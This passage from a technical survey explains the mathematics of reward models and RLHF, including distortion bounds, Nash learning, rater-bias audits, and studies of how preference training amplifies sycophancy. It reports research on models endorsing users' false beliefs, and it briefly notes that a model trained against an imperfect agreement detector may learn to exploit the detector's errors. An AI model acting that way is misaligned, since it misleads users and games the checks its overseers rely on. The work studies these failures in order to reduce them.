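where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version, called categorical, spreads probability over a fixed grid of scores. A wide distribution marks an answer on which the hidden context matters. More data of the same kind would not narrow it, since it represents disagreement in the data and not a shortage of comparisons.

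For a realistic test, they used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In half of its comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which instruction applied to which pair. The researchers used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving harmful help, and checked whether each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

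| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Identified the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

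The cautious versions score each answer at the 1st percentile of its distribution, close to the worst score it might deserve. Without this step, both new models preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model did. The improvement therefore came from the cautious scoring, which the distributions made possible.

The method detected the missing information without help. In the first version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

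This experiment measured which of two prepared answers a reward model scored higher, not what a trained assistant would write. Its hidden context came from the labelling instructions rather than from differences between people. Scoring disputed answers cautiously makes sense when those answers are the dangerous ones. But on a factual question where many raters hold a misconception, the correct answer may be the disputed one, and cautious scoring would penalize it.

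### How much average benefit is at stake

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyzes how large the loss can get. For a given population of users, it divides the average value of the best achievable policy by the average value of the policy a method produces. The method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all populations, assuming that all values lie between 0 and 1 and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. In the two-answer example with s = 50, always giving A yields an average value of 0.36, while the best achievable is 0.70, so the ratio is 1.9.

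Their first result is that some distortion is unavoidable. When each rater supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ).

For s above about 5, this is practically s/2.

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons give no information about which answer is best. With s = 10, about 4.8% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining users value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The small group almost always picks the special answer, while the large group is so close to indifferent that it picks the other answer only 52.5% of the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits the raters 50 to 50. The special answer is worth about 0.048 on average and each of the others about 0.0095, a ratio of five, but a method that uses only these comparisons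 can identify the special answer only by luck.

The formula comes from the bend in the logistic curve. A small difference in value, d, moves the probability of a choice away from 50% by about sd/4. If the curve were straight, a difference of 1 would move the probability by s/4, but the actual shift is σ(s) − 1/2, which is always less than a half. The floor is s/4 divided by σ(s) − 1/2. As s approaches zero, the relevant part of the curve becomes almost straight, so win rates reflect average differences in value almost exactly and the floor approaches 1.

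Even if each rater supplies several comparisons, the floor still applies to methods, including RLHF, that give little probability to an answer that would lose a majority vote against every other answer. Other methods might do better by looking for patterns in each person's choices. Halpern and colleagues describe studies in which two comparisons per rater were enough to recover the whole mix of preference types, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time a rater takes to decide can also indicate how strongly they feel.

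### Condorcet cycles and Nash learning

A single score per answer also cannot represent some majority preferences. Suppose one rater ranks three answers X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. No scores can reproduce it, since X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. With equal scores, the optimal RLHF policy is the reference model.

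Nash learning from human feedback (Munos et al., 2024) replaces scores with a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival policy. In the cycle, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. If one answer beats every other by majority (the Condorcet winner), the policy always gives that answer. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, each rewarded when raters prefer its answer. In practice, a KL penalty keeps both policies near the reference model.

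Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning reaches the floor exactly. Write V(π) for the average value of a policy, π_N for the Nash policy and π_B for the best policy within the same KL limit. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with π_B. The bend in the logistic curve also limits how often a policy of low average value can win. Together these facts give

0 ≤ P(π_N beats π_B) − 1/2 ≤ s · V(π_N)/4 − (σ(s) − 1/2) · V(π_B).

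Rearranging gives V(π_B)/V(π_N) ≤ (s/4)/(σ(s) − 1/2), which puts a floor on the Nash policy's value relative to the best policy's. If people choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, s is about 4.6, and the best policy is at most 2.34 times as good as the Nash policy.

RLHF has weaker guarantees. Without a KL constraint, its distortion is at most the square of the floor, or about 5.5 for s = 4.6. When s is large, the distortion is at least about s, which is twice the floor. These results also apply to DPO, which has the same end point as RLHF.

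Nash learning has a better worst case than RLHF, but it doesn't give a better result every time. In the example with A, B and C, answer A beats each of the others in about 60% of comparisons. Nash learning therefore always gives A, worth 0.36 on average, while unconstrained RLHF gives B, worth 0.70. Nash learning also ignores how strongly people feel, and its guarantee only limits how much damage this can do.

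### RLHF with a KL constraint

RLHF's guarantee gets far worse once the policy must stay near the reference model. The proof uses three answers, here called D, E and F. The figures below follow the proof's construction, with s = 10.

| Users | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

F is by far the best answer and wins almost every comparison. D beats it 0.022% of the time, mostly because of mistakes by the large group, and E beats it 0.025% of the time, mostly because of the tiny group that loves E. Suppose F appears in the comparisons 100,000 times as often as either of the others. The scores of D and E then depend almost entirely on how often they beat F, so E scores slightly higher. D would beat E in 73% of direct comparisons, but these are too rare to change this order.

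Now suppose the reference model almost never gives F and gives D and E equally often. The KL constraint keeps the policy from moving to F, so it moves almost entirely to E, which has a higher score than D. Users get an average value of 0.0002 when 0.10 was available, a factor of about 500, compared with a floor of five. This gap grows exponentially with s. Nash learning avoids this problem because it compares the answers that the policy can give.

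The construction depends on comparisons that nearly all involve an answer the reference model almost never produces. In the InstructGPT pipeline, by contrast, raters compared answers written by the fine-tuned model itself. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how large RLHF's distortion is when the compared answers come from the reference model, and have only the lower bound of about s for that case. The exponential result therefore applies more to reward models trained on old or borrowed comparisons than to the standard procedure.

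They also prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. This matters for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same formula to users' votes, because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. It is unknown whether this has distorted its rankings.

### Unanimous raters and a reward model that disagrees

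If a reward model can set each answer's score independently, it at least preserves unanimous preferences. When every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has a higher Borda count and therefore gets a higher score. But a real reward model calculates all its scores from shared parameters, so changing them to correct one comparison can make another wrong.

Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model fitted to many people's preferences can reverse a preference that every rater shares. Halpern and colleagues restate the result for linear rewards, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Developers can build such a model by freezing a language model's internal representation of the answer and training only a final layer. Under the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses, the best-fitting linear reward reverses a unanimous preference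 for some sets of answers and raters.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a simplified case that has only one rater. Three answers have the features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1), and the rater values half the first feature plus the second. The answers are therefore worth 0.5, 0 and 0.05 to the rater, who ranks the third above the second. If the fitted weights must form a vector of length one, the best fit is about 1.00 on the first feature and 0.06 on the second. The third answer then scores about −0.09 and the second scores 0, which reverses the rater's ranking of the two.

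This happens because the first answer is far from the other two, so the comparisons involving it dominate the loss. The second and third answers are so close together that reversing their order adds very little to the loss. With several raters, an explicit limit on the weights is unnecessary because disagreement restricts them in much the same way. When raters disagree about which answer deserves the higher score, large score gaps increase the loss.

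Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail with more flexible rewards. It can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable bounds on their parameters. Three raters and two features are enough for a failure, but the dataset has to grow with the model. Their construction for polynomials uses 8 answers for degree two and 112 for degree ten. The proof therefore doesn't show that a large network must fail on a given dataset. They conjecture that their results extend to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

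Changing the data can restore unanimity for linear rewards. Each comparison has a direction, from one answer's features to the other's, and a length, which is the distance between them. If the directions cover all possibilities evenly and the lengths are equal, the fitted reward matches every unanimous preference, provided at least two raters differ. Covering the directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

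Large groups of raters rarely agree perfectly, so these results may seem to have little direct practical importance. Hollender and Kraiczy think the results matter more when a short list of written principles replaces the raters. An answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could then still get the higher score.

### Rules that satisfy the majority

A separate 2025 paper by Xiao and colleagues partly defends RLHF. Hollender and Kraiczy describe it as an analysis of RLHF when a single rater labels each comparison. The Borda result shows why this case is favourable. If every pair has exactly one label, an answer's Borda count depends only on how many opponents it beats. When the labels contain no cycle, the best answer beats all the others, the next beats all but one, and so on. The scores then reproduce the recorded ranking, and a Condorcet winner comes first. RLHF therefore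 satisfies the usual majority conditions with respect to the labels.

The weakness is that the "majority" on each pair is one person. If the population splits 60 to 40, a single label matches the minority's choice 40% of the time. Many developers instead take a majority vote among several raters before fitting the reward model. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the fitted model again ranks answers by the number of opponents they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule, and the labels are more reliable. But the majority's choice may not serve users best. In the example with A, B and C, A beats both of the others, so the Copeland rule picks A and gives up 0.34 of average value.

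Hollender and Kraiczy show that the fitted linear reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking even when the data are perfectly even. They doubt that this is always a defect. If two groups have opposite views, a rule that always follows the majority must switch completely from one view to the other when a group grows from 49% to 51%, and a compromise between the two views may be preferable.

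*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) shows how to impose unanimity and majority rule directly. Its example has three answers at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A linear reward can rank them only from left to right or from right to left, so it can never put the middle answer first. The paper therefore adds a separate correction to each answer's score. A linear program finds the smallest total correction for which every unanimously preferred answer wins by a set margin. The program handles majority preferences the same way, after dropping enough of them to break any cycles.

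On the answers in the dataset, this satisfies unanimity and places any Condorcet winner first, whatever the raters prefer. New answers are a problem because they have no correction of their own, so the linear part alone scores them. A second program therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset that records each rater's choices separately, the resulting linear reward violated 16% fewer unanimity and majority preferences than the standard fit, though most of the violations remained.

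### From worst cases to real raters

Distortion is a ratio, so it can be large even when the loss is small. In the population used to prove the lower bound for s = 10, the best answer is five times as good as the others, but the difference is less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the original example with A and B, the ratio is 1.9 but the loss is 0.34. Adding the same amount to everyone's values would shrink either ratio without changing the loss. To know how much users lose in practice, a developer would need the values themselves, for instance from ratings or measured outcomes.

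The sharpness s is also hard to measure, because pooled comparisons can't distinguish unsure raters from groups who are certain of opposite answers. Asking the same people about the same pair more than once would help, since an unsure rater will sometimes change their choice. Audits of preference data can measure how much raters disagree, but that doesn't show how much each rater stands to gain or lose.

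The distortion proofs also treat each prompt separately, but a real reward model uses what it learned on one prompt to score answers to another. This could average out some errors or spread a bad compromise to new questions. The populations in the proofs are designed to produce the worst possible result, and nobody knows how often real groups of raters resemble them.

Even a method with no distortion would give a false answer to a factual question if users, on average, valued it more than the true one. Whether majorities tend to be right about facts is a separate question that depends on what the raters know.

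## Mathematical analysis for factual questions: when rater preferences track the truth

When a question has a true answer, raters' choices can be evidence for it. The quality of this evidence depends on how often each rater is right and whether raters tend to make the same mistakes.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. A group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member is right with the same probability c, which is above one half, and the members' successes and failures are statistically independent. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and that this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. For a group of n, it is the sum

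Σ (n choose k) · cᵏ · (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k greater than n/2.

| Number of raters | Majority right if c = 60% | Majority right if c = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In a large group, the share of correct votes is close to c, so the majority is almost certainly right if c is above one half and almost certainly wrong if it is below. If most raters are wrong about a question, hiring more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

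### Matching and maximising on facts

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the true answer to a question and 40% prefer a false one. A preference-matching policy gives the false answer 40% of the time, however many comparisons it was trained on, because each response in effect reflects the preference of one randomly chosen rater. A policy that only maximises reward always gives the majority's answer, which is true in this case. If the 60% had preferred the false answer, the policy would give that answer every time.

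When raters split 60 to 40, standard RLHF with an even reference model gives the majority's answer 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. This sharpening, which Xiao and colleagues treat as a distortion, puts the majority vote into effect. On factual questions, it is an advantage as long as the majority is usually right. For example, if every question has this 60 to 40 split and the majority is right on 80% of questions, always giving the majority's answer (maximising) is correct 80% of the time, while answering in proportion to the raters' votes (matching) is correct 56% of the time. With this split, maximising is more accurate whenever the majority is right on more than half the questions.

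The drawback is that the remaining errors become consistent. A user who doubts a false answer and asks again will get the same answer from a maximising policy, whereas a matching policy would give varying answers, which would at least show that people disagree.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, reaches a compatible conclusion by distinguishing three roles for a rater's judgement. It can extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, provide evidence about something, or carry authority because the raters represent the public. Where judgements are evidence about an objective fact, Coyne thinks Condorcet's reasoning may justify passing only the majority's verdict to the reward model. But if the fact is what a community finds offensive, the developer wants to know the proportion of raters who gave each verdict, so the reward model should receive those proportions.

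Taking a majority vote before fitting the reward model changes the scores. With individual labels, a 60–40 split in favor of the true answer gives it a lead of 0.41 points. If each label is the majority vote of 11 independent raters, the true answer wins 75% of the time and its lead grows to 1.12 points. Even a preference-matching policy would then be right 75% of the time.

This analysis assumes that raters vote on which answer is true, but they are usually asked which answer is better. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne argues that a rater given such an instruction can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own understanding or community standards, so the labels reflect a mixture of these. A rater who knows that an answer is false but prefers its tone votes for it, just as a misinformed rater does. Coyne recommends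 splitting the task into separate dimensions. For factual accuracy, this would mean choosing raters who know the subject and asking them whether the answer is true, given what they know.

### Why shared misconceptions break the theorem

Raters' votes can be correlated even if the raters never talk to one another, because the same things influenced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names shared evidence, concepts and methods, and working conditions as common causes. In the Great Wall example, many raters may have heard the same myth at school. They also read the same two answers, so a persuasive false answer can mislead all of them. As a result, if one rater is mistaken, the others probably are too.

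An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. On 75% of questions, each rater has a 70% chance of being right. The other 25% involve a popular misconception, and each rater has only a 30% chance. Overall, a rater is right 60% of the time, as in the table above. But a majority vote of 11 raters is right 71% of the time instead of 75%, and a majority vote of 101 is right 75% of the time instead of 98%. Adding more raters can't raise the figure above 75%, because the majority in a large group is almost always wrong on questions that involve a misconception.

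A reward-maximising policy trained on these raters would be right on 75% of questions, compared with 60% for a matching policy. However, it would always give the false answer on the questions with a misconception, where the matching policy would be right 30% of the time.

The theorem requires raters to make independent errors and to be right more often than wrong, and applying it separately to each type of question may satisfy only the first condition. Among questions with the same common causes, the raters' remaining errors may well be independent, but on some types of question raters won't be right more often than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and rejects the idea that very large groups become infallible.

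Developers often check labels by measuring how much raters agree, but raters who share a misconception agree as readily as raters who know the answer. Some developers also select raters who agree with the researchers. According to Coyne, OpenAI used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off in choosing raters for InstructGPT. This probably makes raters more accurate where the researchers are right, but it also makes them more likely to share the researchers' mistakes. Developers can't assume that a rater's own inconsistency is random noise either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that it leaned systematically in particular directions in two preference datasets, though these results concern judgements of harm rather than fact.

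### How optimisation amplifies agreement with false beliefs

The user's opinion can be another common cause. If a prompt says "I think the answer is yes", every rater who compares answers to it sees that opinion and may feel that agreeing is kinder. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when such a tendency makes the trained model more sycophantic.

Write A(x, y) = 1 if an answer endorses the belief in the prompt and A(x, y) = 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy as the average of A over prompts that state or imply a false belief, so errors on prompts where the user signals no belief don't count. As before, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z. Its rate of agreement on a prompt is therefore

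E_π\*[A] = E_ref[A · exp(r/β)] / Z, with Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)],

where E_ref is the average over the reference model's answers. Subtracting the reference model's own rate gives

E_π\*[A] − E_ref[A] = Cov_ref(A, exp(r/β)) / Z.

Since Z is positive, optimisation raises agreement exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with the exponentiated reward among the reference model's answers. In other words, agreeing answers must have a higher average exp(r/β) than correcting ones. Call these two averages m₁ and m₀, and let q be the share of the reference model's answers that agree. The change then equals q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, and the odds of agreement after training are

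[q/(1 − q)] · (m₁/m₀).

If all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers have another, the two-answer formula from the analysis of preference collapse applies. Suppose raters prefer agreement to correction 62% of the time, which gives a reward gap of about 0.5 points. The table shows how often the optimal policy endorses the false belief.

| Reference model agrees | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
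|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 0.016% | 1.5% |

At β = 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. At β = 0.1, the factor is e^5, or about 148. A modest bias among the raters can therefore turn a model that almost always corrects this mistake into one that usually endorses it.

Knowledge in the reference model gives some protection against the amplification, but strong optimisation can overcome it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the amplification is effectively eliminated when the reference model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, because q(1 − q) is then close to zero. The table shows that this holds only for weak optimisation. With q = 1%, q(1 − q) is just 0.0099, but at β = 0.1 agreement still rises by 59 percentage points, because (m₁ − m₀)/Z is about 60.

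The same mechanism can improve accuracy. If raters preferred correction to agreement 62% of the time, a model that initially agreed 30% of the time would agree 21% of the time after training with β = 1, and 0.3% of the time with β = 0.1.

### Weak and strong optimisation

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change in agreement is then approximately

q(1 − q) · (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting) / β.

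With q = 30%, a gap of 0.5 and β = 10, this predicts a rise of 1.05 percentage points, and the exact figure is 1.06. When optimisation is weak, a developer can therefore predict the direction of the change from the average score of each group of answers.

The highest scores matter more as optimisation gets stronger. Shapira and colleagues give a construction in which this reverses the direction of the change in agreement. For example, suppose the reference model agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores 1. A tenth of the correcting answers score 3 and the rest score 0, so corrections average 0.3. At β = 2, agreement rises from 50% to 55%. At β = 0.5, where optimisation is stronger, it falls to 15%, because the optimal policy gives most of its probability to the few excellent corrections. A few very high-scoring sycophantic answers would have the opposite effect.

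Best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score, works in much the same way. An answer wins if none of the other N − 1 draws scores higher. Let U be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Shapira and colleagues show that, if no two draws tie, selection changes the rate of agreement by

N · Cov_ref(A, U^(N−1)).

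This describes exactly what best-of-N does, whereas the formula for the optimal policy assumes that training reaches an ideal end point. It depends only on the order of the scores. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correcting one, best-of-N picks an agreeing answer whenever the N draws include one. A model that agrees 1% of the time would then agree 15% of the time with 16 draws and 47% with 64.

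### How rater bias produces the reward gap

Since optimisation only amplifies a tilt already in the reward, Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt to the raters' comparisons. They focus on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. The mixed-pair bias, B, is the average, over all possible mixed pairs, of the log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters accurately and there are unlimited comparisons, the fitted score difference for each pair equals its log-odds, so the gap in mean reward equals B.

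This average can be negative even if agreeing answers win most mixed pairs. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of mixed pairs overall, but the absurd ones lose so heavily that B is about −0.09. By the weak-optimisation rule, training should make the model less sycophantic.

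With these numbers, however, agreement falls only if β is above about 10. At β = 0.1, it rises from 30% to 96%, because the optimal policy drops the absurd answers and keeps the plausible ones. Kirk and colleagues trained with a β far smaller than 10, so the average reward gap could wrongly predict the effect of real training. Comparing m₁ with m₀ at the β used in training would be a safer test, though it needs enough sampled answers to include the rare high scores.

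Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean reward gap is then at least

B − ε/(d(1 − d)),

where ε is the model's average error in predicting the outcomes of mixed pairs, and all actual and predicted probabilities lie between d and 1 − d. With d = 0.1, a bias of 0.5 guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below 4.5 percentage points. They also construct a set of four answers whose B is 0.32, although the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07 points.

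Raters might favour agreement for two reasons. An agreeing answer can seem more supportive or polite, even to a rater who knows the belief is false. Shapira and colleagues cite an audit by Sharma and colleagues that found a preference for answers matching the user's beliefs after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Or the rater may share the misconception and pick the answer they believe. The two effects can add up. If 40% of raters share the false belief and always endorse it, 37% of the rest need to choose agreement out of politeness for the overall split to reach 62 to 38.

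Raters can favour whichever answer the user leans towards without favouring one side of the issue overall. A dataset with equal numbers of prompts from users leaning towards "yes" and towards "no" would look balanced, but it would still teach the reward model to favour agreement with the user.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is the most likely to share the belief expressed in the prompt. Using separate raters should then reduce sycophancy. They did not test this. Separate raters would help less if the misconception is widespread or if politeness is the main cause of the bias.

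### Measuring the tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such reward gaps are using factual questions from an existing sycophancy test, which draws on sources such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and hesitantly guesses that it can. In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

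For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to put factual accuracy first. Two language models wrote the answers. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored them.

On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, agreeing answers had a higher average score than corrective ones. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the remaining 60 to 70% of prompts, corrective answers scored higher, so the reward models did distinguish truth from error on most questions.

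The two groups of answers came from different instructions, so they may also differ in style. An answer written under an instruction to support the user may sound warmer or more assured, and a reward model may score it higher for that reason. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts are also doubtful examples of sycophancy. In one template, the user suggests the correct answer, and one published example is a question about the model's favourite colour. The 30 to 40% is therefore a rough estimate of how often these reward models favour a false belief, and it counts a tiny gap in reward the same as a large one.

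They then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different model, which had undergone supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts tilted towards agreement and less sycophantic on prompts tilted towards correction.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the same reward model defined the two groups and selected the answers. The test still shows that a tilt measured on answers written to instructions carries over to answers another model gives without them. Shapira and colleagues also found that a version of the fine-tuned model that had gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model itself on the full set of prompts. That agrees with the theory, but the comparison covers only one pair of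 models.

The measured shares suggest how stronger optimisation would affect sycophancy overall. Assume, for illustration, that 35% of prompts have a gap of 0.5 in favour of agreement and the rest have an equal gap in favour of correction. At β = 0.1, a model that agreed 30% of the time on every prompt before training would agree 35% of the time on average afterwards. A model that started at 1% would rise to 21%, and one that started at 50% would fall to 35%. Whether preference training makes a model more sycophantic on average therefore depends partly on how often it agreed before training. In the 30% case, the average changes little, but the model endorses almost every false belief on prompts where the gap favours agreement and corrects almost every one on the others.

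### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a change to the reward that stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy. Among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the reference model does, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF solution. There is exactly one. It is the policy that results from ordinary RLHF with the reward

r(x, y) − λ(x) · A(x, y) on prompts with a false belief,

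where

λ(x) = max{0, β · log(m₁/m₀)}.

The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by exp(−λ/β). Choosing λ so that this factor equals m₀/m₁ returns the odds of agreement to their starting value. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed. In the example with a reward gap of 0.5, λ is 0.5 at any β, so the penalty removes the gap. Within each group, answers keep the proportions that RLHF without the penalty would have given them, so a clear correction can still gain probability relative to a muddled one.

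The penalty guarantees only that the trained model won't endorse false beliefs more often than the reference model does. If the reference model endorses a false belief 30% of the time, the trained model will still do so 30% of the time. A penalty larger than λ could lower that rate.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt takes a lot of computation and may not generalise to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single λ that keeps the average rate of agreement at its original level. This is a much weaker safeguard. In the example with 35% of prompts tilted towards agreement, β = 0.1 and a starting rate of 30%, a λ of about 0.24 brings the average back to 30%. The model would still endorse the false belief in 86% of its answers to the tilted prompts, balanced in the average by almost always correcting it on the others.

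Either version needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe on the model's internal activations. They warn that an answer can endorse a belief through selective framing without stating agreement, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

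The formula also applies the penalty only where the user's belief is false, so the developer must know which beliefs are false. Penalising agreement on every prompt would discourage the model from confirming users' true beliefs. For questions with a known answer, a developer could instead reward correct answers directly. The penalty is more useful if a model trained on known misconceptions applies what it learned to other questions. Nobody knows whether a model would do this, because Shapira and colleagues did not train one with the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but leave open whether their own smaller correction would preserve more of the benefits of preference training.

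## Audits of preference data and reward models

Optimisation amplifies any bias that raters' choices introduce into the reward. Researchers therefore try to measure the size and direction of that bias by auditing existing comparisons, or the scores that a finished reward model gives, without training a new assistant.

### Which factual errors raters notice

Factual errors can be harder to spot than bad style because finding them may take a search. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how far people's overall ratings reflect such errors. They collected 900 answers to requests to summarise a news article, describe a product or explain how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the answers, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked each answer for ten types of error, including factual mistakes,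 repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A different group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the supplied text lowered it much less. A reward model that learned these weights would tend to prefer a wrong answer to no answer, which is a bad preference for questions that the language model can't answer correctly.

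The low weight on factual errors may mean that raters didn't care about the errors or that they didn't notice them. In a second experiment that bears on this question, Hosking and colleagues gave the models a hidden instruction about tone and collected 1,500 new answers. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, that contained a factual error.

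| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex, technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did in ordinary answers, less than a tenth as many in assertive answers, and more than half as many in cautious ones. Complex language had little effect on the crowdworkers' marking. The researchers checked 300 answers across five conditions, or about 60 per condition, so the rise in their figure from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is too large to be chance, although Hosking and colleagues accept that their own labels were not strictly unbiased.

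Part of the gap may come from how the workers' marks were combined. In the first experiment, four workers judged each answer and the most common verdict counted, with ties averaged. The second experiment used a similar procedure. If each worker independently noticed 30% of the errors, the combined verdicts would show only about 22% of them. If only one worker looked up a claim and found an error, the others would usually outvote that worker, and the error would go unrecorded. The same would happen in any preference dataset that keeps only the majority's verdict.

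The cautious answers had the fewest errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but they received the lowest quality scores. Across all answers, perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. This doesn't prove that raters reward confidence for its own sake, since a good answer may sound more assured. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which would lower the scores regardless of tone.

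Workers who had just checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely than other workers' scores did. Asking raters to check the facts before choosing should therefore be an inexpensive way to give accuracy more weight, though it can't help with errors they still miss.

### How much raters reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the qualities that predict which answer a rater chooses. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted

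P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(Σ wᵢφᵢ),

where φᵢ is +1 if the first answer has more of feature i, −1 if the second has more and 0 if they are equal, and wᵢ is the weight of the feature. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that adds up 23 readable qualities. It predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, managed about 72%, so the features capture most of what a large network could learn from these comparisons.

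No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences consistently had one of the largest effects, although an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

At β = 0.1, a 56 to 44 preference for agreement would turn a reference model that agreed with the user half the time into one that agreed 92% of the time, if the answers were otherwise alike.

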